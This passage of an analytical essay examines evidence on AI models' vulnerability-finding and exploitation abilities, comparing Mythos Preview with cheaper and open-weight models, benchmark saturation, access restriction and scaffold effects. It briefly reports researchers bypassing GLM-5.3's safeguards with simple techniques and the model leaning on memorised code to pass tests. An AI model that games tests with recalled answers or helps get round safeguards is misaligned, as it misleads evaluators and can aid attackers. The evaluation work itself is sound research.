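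Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs. But its three correct answers on the repaired code are weak evidence, because a model that raises false alarms 60% of the time would still get three in a row right about 6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120b had also failed the Java exercise, where the code was safe, while GPT-OSS-20b had passed that exercise but did not recognise the repaired code as safe.

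The false-alarm rate matters so much because flaws are rare. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are flawed. A model with full sensitivity, meaning that it catches every real flaw, produces 10 true reports. If it also raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the sound functions, it produces

9,990 × 2/3 = 6,660 false reports.

Only one report in 667 is then real. At fifteen minutes each, checking them all would take more than 1,600 hours. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 100 false reports, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before true reports were as common as false ones.

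The two-thirds rate may not carry over to a whole codebase. Repaired code is probably harder to judge than ordinary code, because it still contains the suspicious copying operation and differs from the flawed version only by a small check. Many ordinary functions contain nothing that looks dangerous. Fort also suspects that his prompt nudged the models towards finding something. All 18 runs tested a single function, so they can't provide a reliable rate for any kind of code. Still, most of these models could not tell the flaw from its repair, so it is unclear how much they understood when they flagged the original.

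### Giving the models a whole file

Several groups repeated the exercise with less help. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. Both models were publicly available, but neither was small or especially cheap. The model first planned how to divide a file into chunks, then a separate agent examined each chunk and could read other files.

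Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models eight times each and classed two of them as open-source. It gave them the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), from University College London, tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos. These models had tools for reading and searching the code, and a human marked their answers against the public fixes.

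AISLE built a new scanner for the same purpose. Fort's *System Over Model* describes it as deliberately simple. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, a second request looks for flaws, and several rounds of triage follow to reject the false ones. The models can search the repository for relevant text but can't run code. The table shows how many runs found each flaw when the model was given the right file but wasn't told which function contained it.

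| Test | Models | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Three frontier, two open-source | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Vidoc Security | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| David and Gervais | GPT-5.5, a Claude Opus model and Kimi K2 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Fort's scanner | Six models, three of them open-weight | 13 of 18 | Not reported |

The Semgrep figures include only runs in which the flawed function was the model's main finding. In another 18 runs, the model mentioned the function as a secondary finding. The one success on OpenBSD was only a partial explanation.

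When Semgrep gave the models only the FreeBSD function, four of the five reported the flaw as their main finding in a combined 31 of 32 runs. Semgrep's accounts of the fifth model's results, from DeepSeek R1, are inconsistent. Semgrep's headline, that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", is therefore harsher on the models than its data support. But the increase from 2 successes to at least 31 shows how much Fort had helped the models by isolating the function.

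A scaffold can help by narrowing down the code a model has to read at once. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's, probably because each of Vidoc's agents had only a small part of the file to read. For FreeBSD, the model, not Vidoc's staff, divided the file into 42 chunks. Vidoc Security's published run log shows that the model's plan had already listed the flawed function among the sensitive areas. These results are good evidence for Fort's view that the system matters, at least when the model is strong.

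Vidoc also marked more generously, counting a run as a success if any one of its many agents found the flaw. It does not report how many false findings the other agents produced. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, roughly what Anthropic's successful OpenBSD run cost. Anthropic's total bill was larger because it included 999 other runs. Vidoc, which sells its own scanning product, similarly says the hard part is validating and prioritising what the models find.

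David and Gervais required each agent to submit a single finding, so a model had to choose its best candidate. The models usually settled early on a plausible but wrong one. Kimi K2 proposed 21 candidates over 18 attempts and none matched a target, although it had flagged the FreeBSD function every time in Fort's test. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts. The Claude model succeeded once, but that result may come from an older model than the paper states, because the paper labels it Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier for Opus 4, from May 2025.

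With Fort's scanner, the false-alarm rate on the repaired file fell to 1 run in 18, but some of this improvement came with more missed flaws. Among the three models used in both of his tests, false alarms fell from 4 in 9 runs to 1 in 9, and detections fell from 9 in 9 to 6 in 9. Triage may not explain all of the missed detections, because a whole file is harder than a single function. If the scanner's overall rates applied to each function in the imaginary codebase, it would produce about 555 false reports and 7 true ones.

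That may still be too favourable. The test seems to have counted only new reports of the repaired flaw, so a run could have included other false reports about the same file and still passed.

### Flaws beyond the famous two

The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws were Anthropic's showcase examples, and only two of the thousands it claimed. In *Will It Mythos?*, the pseudonymous programmer swelljoe (2026) tested other models on nine flaws that Mythos had found and that became public too late to be in those models' training data. Each model got the file containing the flaw and access to the rest of the code, but no hint about what to look for. GPT-5.5, the Chinese model MiMo and Google's small open-weight Gemma 4 each found four of the nine.

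This is the best result for a small model on a varied set of flaws, but the evidence is weak. Most models had one attempt at each flaw, while Gemma had extra attempts because its software kept crashing. The models had internet access and could have looked up the answers, though swelljoe saw no sign that they did. Swelljoe kept only flaws that Claude Opus could recognise when pointed to them, which would have excluded any that only Mythos could understand.

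The benchmark also gives some evidence that a better scaffold doesn't always help. In early runs, swelljoe tested models with full coding agents and with a basic set of tools, and no model did better with an agent.

Some flaws were not correctly identified in any test that reported results for individual flaws. One was a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic had described in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. It causes trouble only when a counter reaches one particular value. Neither of Vidoc's models identified it exactly. David and Gervais's three models made nine attempts in total, and all failed.

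### Searching more than one file

Even a whole-file test gives the model the right file to read. Fort argues that this doesn't matter for his scanner, since it reads every file separately and would reach the right one eventually. He ran it with GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's cheapest model, on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. After triage, hundreds of findings remained. His team sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 or 40 with help from coding assistants.

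The sweep found new flaws. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and another was a memory error that appeared to be about 26 years old. The FreeBSD security team had not yet settled how severe that error was. So a very cheap model can help find real flaws. Fort put the computing cost of the whole project, including the tests on known flaws, at under $100, but that excludes the time people spent on review. He also doesn't give the share of findings that were real, and nobody checked the hundreds lower down the list.

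*System Over Model, Tested*, an independent rerun by the security researcher who writes as clearbluejar, gives a better idea of that share. The researcher ran Fort's scanner with small open-weight models on a part of the FreeBSD kernel with about 50 files, including the one with the showcase flaw. With one version of Gemma 4, the scanner began with 157 candidates and kept 30 after triage. The researcher read all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, which wasn't the flaw that Mythos had found. A run with GPT-OSS-20b kept 21 findings, which didn't include that flaw either.

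The misses were partly due to chance. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it through triage in 11 of 14 repeats. Fort was therefore largely right that his scanner, given a few tries, would find the flaw in a larger search. But repeating the scan did not remove the other 29 reports.

An additional stage, in which the same model was asked to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it, helped more and cut the 30 findings to 5. The showcase flaw was not among the 30, so clearbluejar fed in a report of it separately, and the filter kept it in all five runs. This suggests that better scaffolding can remove much of the noise without a better model. The test was small, though, and the researcher developed the filter on the same findings used to judge it.

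### AISLE's later claims

Fort later made a stronger claim for AISLE in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, writing that the company matches Mythos at discovering zero-days, though not at writing exploits. He compared public credits for confirmed flaws. AISLE and Anthropic had three each in one FreeBSD release cycle. The advisory for OpenSSL's April 2026 release credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

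The maintainers confirmed these flaws, which makes them better evidence of useful discovery than any of the rediscovery tests. But the counts are a weak way to compare the two systems, because they depend on where each company looked and for how long. In addition, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic said it had found were still unpatched in April, so few of them could appear in a public tally. AISLE also uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's, so its record supports the view that the system matters but is little evidence of what a small open-weight model can do.

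Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, made a more direct comparison by running Mythos and other frontier models in the same scaffold. The other models found "a fair number" of the same flaws. Mythos stood out for its ability to prove that a suspected flaw was real. It wrote code to trigger the flaw, ran the code and tried again if it failed.

Open models can even outperform Mythos on other types of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* looked at web flaws that let one user reach another user's data. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by share of known flaws found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. But Semgrep scored Mythos with a different method from the others and ran it inside a product that searches for many types of flaw at once.

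AISLE has shifted its emphasis. In April, Fort called detection of the FreeBSD flaw "commoditized". In July, AISLE published an article subtitled *Why Discovery Is Not Commoditizing*. Both claims can be true if recognising a simple flaw in a given function is easy but the rest of the work is still hard. AISLE sells the rest of that work, so both claims also suit its commercial interests.

### Which stages the cheap models matched

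Small models clearly matched Mythos at detecting the FreeBSD flaw once someone had isolated the relevant function. They only partly matched it on the OpenBSD flaw, where one of eight gave a full explanation after a strong hint. When models had to read a whole file, almost all the successes on OpenBSD came from Claude Opus 4.6, which is public but not small.

It is less clear how well cheap models can search for bugs. Fort's sweep shows that a cheap model can find real flaws among 35,000 files, but nobody has measured what share of Mythos's findings such a sweep would recover. The best available figure, four out of nine, comes from a test in which the model was told which file to examine.

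On triage, the small models look much worse. In clearbluejar's first run, one of 30 findings was real. Ottenheimer, a critic of Anthropic, relays the company's figure that 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos findings checked by people were real. Those were only about 8% of the total, so the rate for the rest is unknown. The comparison is also unfair to the small models, because Mythos could run the software and use AddressSanitizer, while Fort's scanner could only read code. That difference may explain part of the gap. A small model with the same tools might do much better, but none of these tests included one.

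None of them tested exploitation either. Fort asked some models to discuss in writing how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and he thought their answers were good, but nobody ran an exploit. He accepts that exploitation may be where a model like Mythos really differs. Vidoc also did not attempt an exploit.

This omission matters for the decision to restrict Mythos, because Anthropic was concerned that the model could both find flaws and turn them into attacks. Attackers need an exploit, but defenders can repair a flaw without one, so AISLE's results are good news for defenders who lack access to Mythos. If a developer tested models by giving them the flawed function and asking what is wrong with it, a model with 3.6 billion active parameters could tie with Mythos, and the developer might conclude that restricting Mythos achieves nothing. On Anthropic's exploit test, however, Mythos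 far outperformed even Claude Opus 4.6.

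## Whether Mythos Preview's benchmark lead showed up in real software, and how long it lasts

Sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview soon pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, but couldn't determine how much better the model was at finding flaws.

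### Fifteen benchmarks in one index

Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and combined them into a single measure, the Cyber-ECI, adapted from its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average of the scores would be misleading, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. The method behind the general index instead gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*, and assumes that

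score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

A model's expected score depends on its capability relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Fitting this relationship to all known scores at once puts every model on the same scale, even models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Some benchmarks contain tasks that no model could solve, so Epoch AI lowered the maximum score for those benchmarks. For instance, ExploitGym has 898 software flaws, but its developers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test asks for. Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%, and found that any maximum from 50% upwards gave much the same result.

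The index could not remove the differences in protocol. Some scores come from a single attempt at each task, while Anthropic's test on Ethereum smart contracts counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. Many of the scores also come from the models' developers. Most of the tests measure exploitation and only one is explicitly about defence, so the index mainly measures skill at attack.

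Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the estimated four-month difference between the models is quite uncertain. Much of Mythos's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the smart-contract test and the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

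### Why the two models had looked equal

One reason was that two versions of the model shared the name Mythos Preview. Some early benchmark results came from an internal checkpoint, a copy saved before training had finished, and that copy really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

The sceptics were right about the model they had numbers for, but a developer could make the same mistake with more serious consequences. If it finds a checkpoint below a threshold and then keeps training, it can't assume that the model it releases will also be below the threshold. It would have to test again, or leave a safety buffer large enough to cover any capability gains from the remaining training.

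The other reason was saturation: scores on several of the tests first used to compare the two models were close to the maximum. In the equation above, a small increase in capability changes the score by an amount proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the current score. That product is 0.25 at a score of 50% but about 0.03 at 97%. An improvement that adds ten points in the middle of the scale would add about one point near the top, and a few badly written tasks could easily hide it.

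A saturated benchmark can make two models look equally capable when they aren't. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives results from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) for its model GLM-5.3, a later Chinese open-weight model. On CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers essentially saturated, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

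If a company had based its threshold on CyberGym, the test would still have shown that both models could trigger known flaws. But their tied scores would be poor evidence about marginal risk, and raising the threshold would hardly help because current scores are already close to the maximum.

### Vulnerability counts and the money behind them

No comparable unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at public vulnerability records. It counted vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Epoch AI expected the figures to grow, because vulnerabilities often enter the public record some time after they are discovered.

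This looks like strong evidence that the benchmark lead carried over to real software, but the organisations got a better model and far more money to spend on searching at about the same time. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak.

The May figure is about 3.6 times the baseline number of vulnerabilities. The whole increase could come from spending 3.6 times as much on searching, with each dollar finding as many flaws as before, or from spending 1.8 times as much if Mythos doubled the number of flaws found per dollar. The public count fits both explanations equally well, and many others. Additional spending on the same code probably finds fewer flaws per dollar, which makes the calculation even harder.

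Separating the two would require testing an older model and Mythos with the same code, scaffold and budget. Each would need a fresh copy of the code, so that neither benefited from the other's repairs. Reviewers who didn't know which model had produced a report would decide which flaws were real, and their time would count towards the cost. Repeating the trial at several budgets would show whether the older model could catch up with more money. Cloudflare's comparison comes closest so far, but its published results are too vague to calculate how many real flaws each model found per dollar.

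The figures for the Firefox browser are slightly more informative because the new scaffold and Mythos were introduced in stages. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts about 25 security fixes a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and a new scaffold were in use, and 423 in April. He attributes about 234 of the April fixes to the same pipeline running Mythos (271, less about 37 that weren't Mythos's). He infers that both the scaffold and the model made a large difference. That seems likely, but his figures don't show how much more computing time the April search used.

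Glasswing's partners were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Amazon's cloud business said Mythos was better than earlier models and had found further improvements to heavily tested code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported completing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it used several frontier models, including OpenAI's. All these organisations had received free credits, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral.

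### One flaw in curl

The maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, were less impressed. Curl runs on billions of devices, and its code is among the most heavily audited. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the first Mythos scan found a single low-severity vulnerability.

The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report that Stenberg received on 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Mythos also listed about twenty bugs that it did not classify as security flaws, and hardly any were false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found better or more advanced problems than earlier tools, and concluded that the excitement was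 "primarily marketing".

Stenberg acknowledges that those earlier tools had a considerable advantage. AISLE's product, OpenAI's Codex Security and another AI scanner had prompted two or three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities, so Mythos could find only the flaws that remained.

Epoch AI gives one scan too much weight when it takes the result as a sign that earlier models had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. In late May, Stenberg expected the year's total to reach thirty vulnerabilities before the end of June. By November, he writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, it was 81. Some of the later flaws may have been in new code, and newer models may have found others, but the code is unlikely to have been nearly free of flaws in May. Flaws kept turning up as the search continued, so a single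 short report can't establish the limit of what Mythos could do.

Curl had an even steeper increase than the 21 Glasswing organisations, although the Mythos scan contributed just one flaw. stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* (2026) lists only nine vulnerabilities published for curl in 2025. According to Stenberg, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. A large increase is therefore possible when many people search with many different models.

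In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real defect, a far better rate than the small models achieved in AISLE's scanner, but most were not security flaws. Curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, and Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the service uses. If it uses a model of Mythos's class, the result still counts somewhat against Epoch AI's view that better judgement of severity is one of Mythos's main advantages.

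### How soon open-weight models caught up

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months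 older. AISI considers the higher figure weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than it measured.

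Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability is similar, averaging four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. An earlier edition estimated three months. But the closed models in AISI's comparison all came out before Mythos, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jump.

Two later releases tested that. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos had been the first model to do so, just over three months earlier. But Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. On ExploitBench it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the leading models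 achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the model's parameters for two weeks because of its cyber abilities (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). When Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, it produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference of six could easily be due to chance.

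| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| First completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | 3 months |
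| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |

The lag is shortest when one success is enough and longest when a model has to perform well throughout a long operation. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise attributes the remaining gap more to reliability and efficiency over long tasks than to basic security knowledge. Cheaper models will reach a threshold sooner if it depends on whether a model can ever complete an attack than if it depends on how often the model succeeds.

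Memorised material may have helped GLM-5.3. Irregular tested the model on flaws planted in open-source code. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of these runs, the model had already found the flaw and used the recalled code only as support.

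But a model can't find previously unknown flaws by remembering them. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) recounts that Epoch AI used the model to build a similar attack on Firefox. Because people took part, this work doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos when working alone. It does suggest that, less than five months after the restriction began, someone with expertise could get much of what Anthropic had wanted to keep from attackers.

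By then closed models had also improved. AISI built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run with the newer Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a router mistake made it easier to enter than AISI had intended. Open models have caught up with April's Mythos Preview, but probably not with the autumn's best closed models.

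### What a few months of restriction can achieve

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It never expected the restriction to keep this capability rare for long. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the head start. The researchers also used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. Nobody can withdraw such a model once it is public, so defenders have to make any repairs that depend on a head start before its release.

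Restricting access to a model may also prolong its lead by slowing imitators. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an unauthorised distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If the researchers are right, rivals need access to a model's answers to copy it quickly.

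But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 security fixes for Firefox and found a median of 19 days between a fix and the release that contained it. For business software, the delay is typically many weeks or months. During this time, attackers can study a published fix to work out the flaw it repairs, so publishing more fixes faster can also give them more flaws to exploit.

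About 143 days passed between the announcement of Mythos and the date Z.ai had set for releasing GLM-5.3's parameters. With a 19-day delay in reaching Firefox users, a fix had to be ready by day 124 to arrive before that date. If a company needed 90 days to install a fix, the fix had to be ready by day 53. Somebody had to find the flaw, confirm it and write the fix by those deadlines.

The people who do this work are often overloaded. In the spring, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. Since 26 October the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Curl also got less direct help from Glasswing than it could have. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos, waited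 for weeks and eventually received a report from a scan that someone else had run.

A more basic objection is that the danger was never large enough to need a head start. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public evidence of new harm. Within weeks, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

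The quiet first month is weak support for him. GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had spent months using Mythos to look for flaws, so its release can't show what would have happened without that work. Wiblin adds that attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, or may have broken into systems undetected. Black October is equally unclear evidence for the other side, because a disclosure may mean that a defender found the flaw first.

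The head start was probably worth having for browsers and other software that updates itself within weeks. For systems that take months to update, it was too short to help much unless their owners started preparing before they knew about specific flaws. This is why Wiblin thinks the sceptics drew the wrong lesson from GPT-5.5's similar scores. If two companies already had the capability in April, restricting one model would achieve less, but defenders would have even less time to prepare.

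## The same model in different scaffolds

Cloudflare compared Mythos with other frontier models by running them all in the same scaffold. The reverse experiment keeps the model and tasks fixed and changes only the scaffold, which shows how much of a score depends on software that people other than the model's developer can replace. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2026. Some found no measurable effect, but in one, changing the scaffold moved a score by more than a third of the scale.

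### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds, and Starace registered predictions before collecting data.

In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses its next action. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, then reviews the answer and decides whether to continue. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, and a fresh copy of the model follows that plan.

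The table gives the share of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, which GAIA calls Level 2. Every attempt that ended in an error counts as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap across all three (points) | Gap between the two planning scaffolds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 2 |
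| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

Starace's headline figure is a gap of 28 points for Opus, between 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. That figure leaves out attempts that ended early because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. The table counts those attempts as wrong, which reduces the gap to 14 points. The error affected 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and none of its ReAct attempts. If Opus had answered all 43 correctly, the gap would be about 31 points.

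The defect affected attempts that had run long enough for the software to trim earlier material from the conversation. Those attempts were probably harder than average, so leaving them out may make the two planning scaffolds look better than they are.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of how the scaffold organises the work. The last column of the table avoids this problem by leaving ReAct out, and Opus's gap falls to 4 points.

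The study's most surprising result contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With the defective attempts excluded, the Level 2 gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the strongest of the three. On the easier Level 1 questions, the gaps did shrink as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

But the rejection depends on ReAct. Between the two planning scaffolds, which have equal tools, Haiku's score varies by far the most at both levels, mainly because the planner-then-executor scaffold lowers it. On Level 1, that scaffold cut Haiku's score from 46% to 23%, while no other model's score differed by more than 6 points between the two. Strong models' scores may therefore depend little on how a scaffold organises their work and still rise a lot with better tools.

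Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to save money, although the registered plan was to leave it on. Reasoning is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. A scaffold that makes a model plan probably helps less if the model already plans in its reasoning, so a developer testing at the strongest settings might see smaller gaps. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, and Starace did not run a planned check on questions with secret answers.

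Even so, the table shows a cheaper model apparently matching a stronger one. Sonnet scored 62% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and Opus scored 56% in ReAct. Opus leads by 8 points when both use the planner-actor-rater scaffold, so those two results alone could wrongly suggest that Sonnet is the better model. Sonnet's result also cost $1.20 per correct answer, the most of the fifteen combinations at that level, even though Sonnet has a lower price per token.

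### Scaffolds that made little difference

METR, a research organisation, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It usually runs models in ReAct or in Triframe, a scaffold in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Critics suspected that these scaffolds made models look weaker than they are, since AI companies put far more work into commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex.

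In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. To see whether chance could explain the differences, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to make further changes, though there was no user to accept. METR thinks extra instructions not to give up early might moderately improve the commercial scaffolds. The comparison also slightly favoured METR's own scaffolds, because each model ran in the one where it had done better in preliminary tests (ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5).

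In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks came mainly from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs graded by unit tests. Liu and Han then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier studies lacked.

On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching the model changed 26%. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Researchers who ran each scaffold once could easily mistake this kind of variation for a scaffold effect. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, even a real difference of 13 points would go undetected about half the time.

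They did find some real effects, but the direction varied by model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with the small model Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in scientific work, where neither Claude Code nor Codex was consistently better across four models.

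One of Liu and Han's side tests is relevant to Starace's decision to switch reasoning off. With reasoning on, one Qwen model scored highest in mini-SWE-agent. Without reasoning, its score fell 11 points there and rose 2 to 3 points in the more elaborate scaffolds, so mini-SWE-agent went from first place to last. The test used only 45 tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the best scaffold for a model can depend on whether reasoning is on.

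An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 private programming tasks to compare the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models with a neutral one. On average, one company's scaffold scored about one point higher than the neutral one and the other's about one point lower. But with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower on repairing existing software and 24 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest problems, so it needs a fresh test. If the split is real, which scaffold scores higher could depend on a benchmark's mix of tasks.

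### The same score for a hundredth of the price

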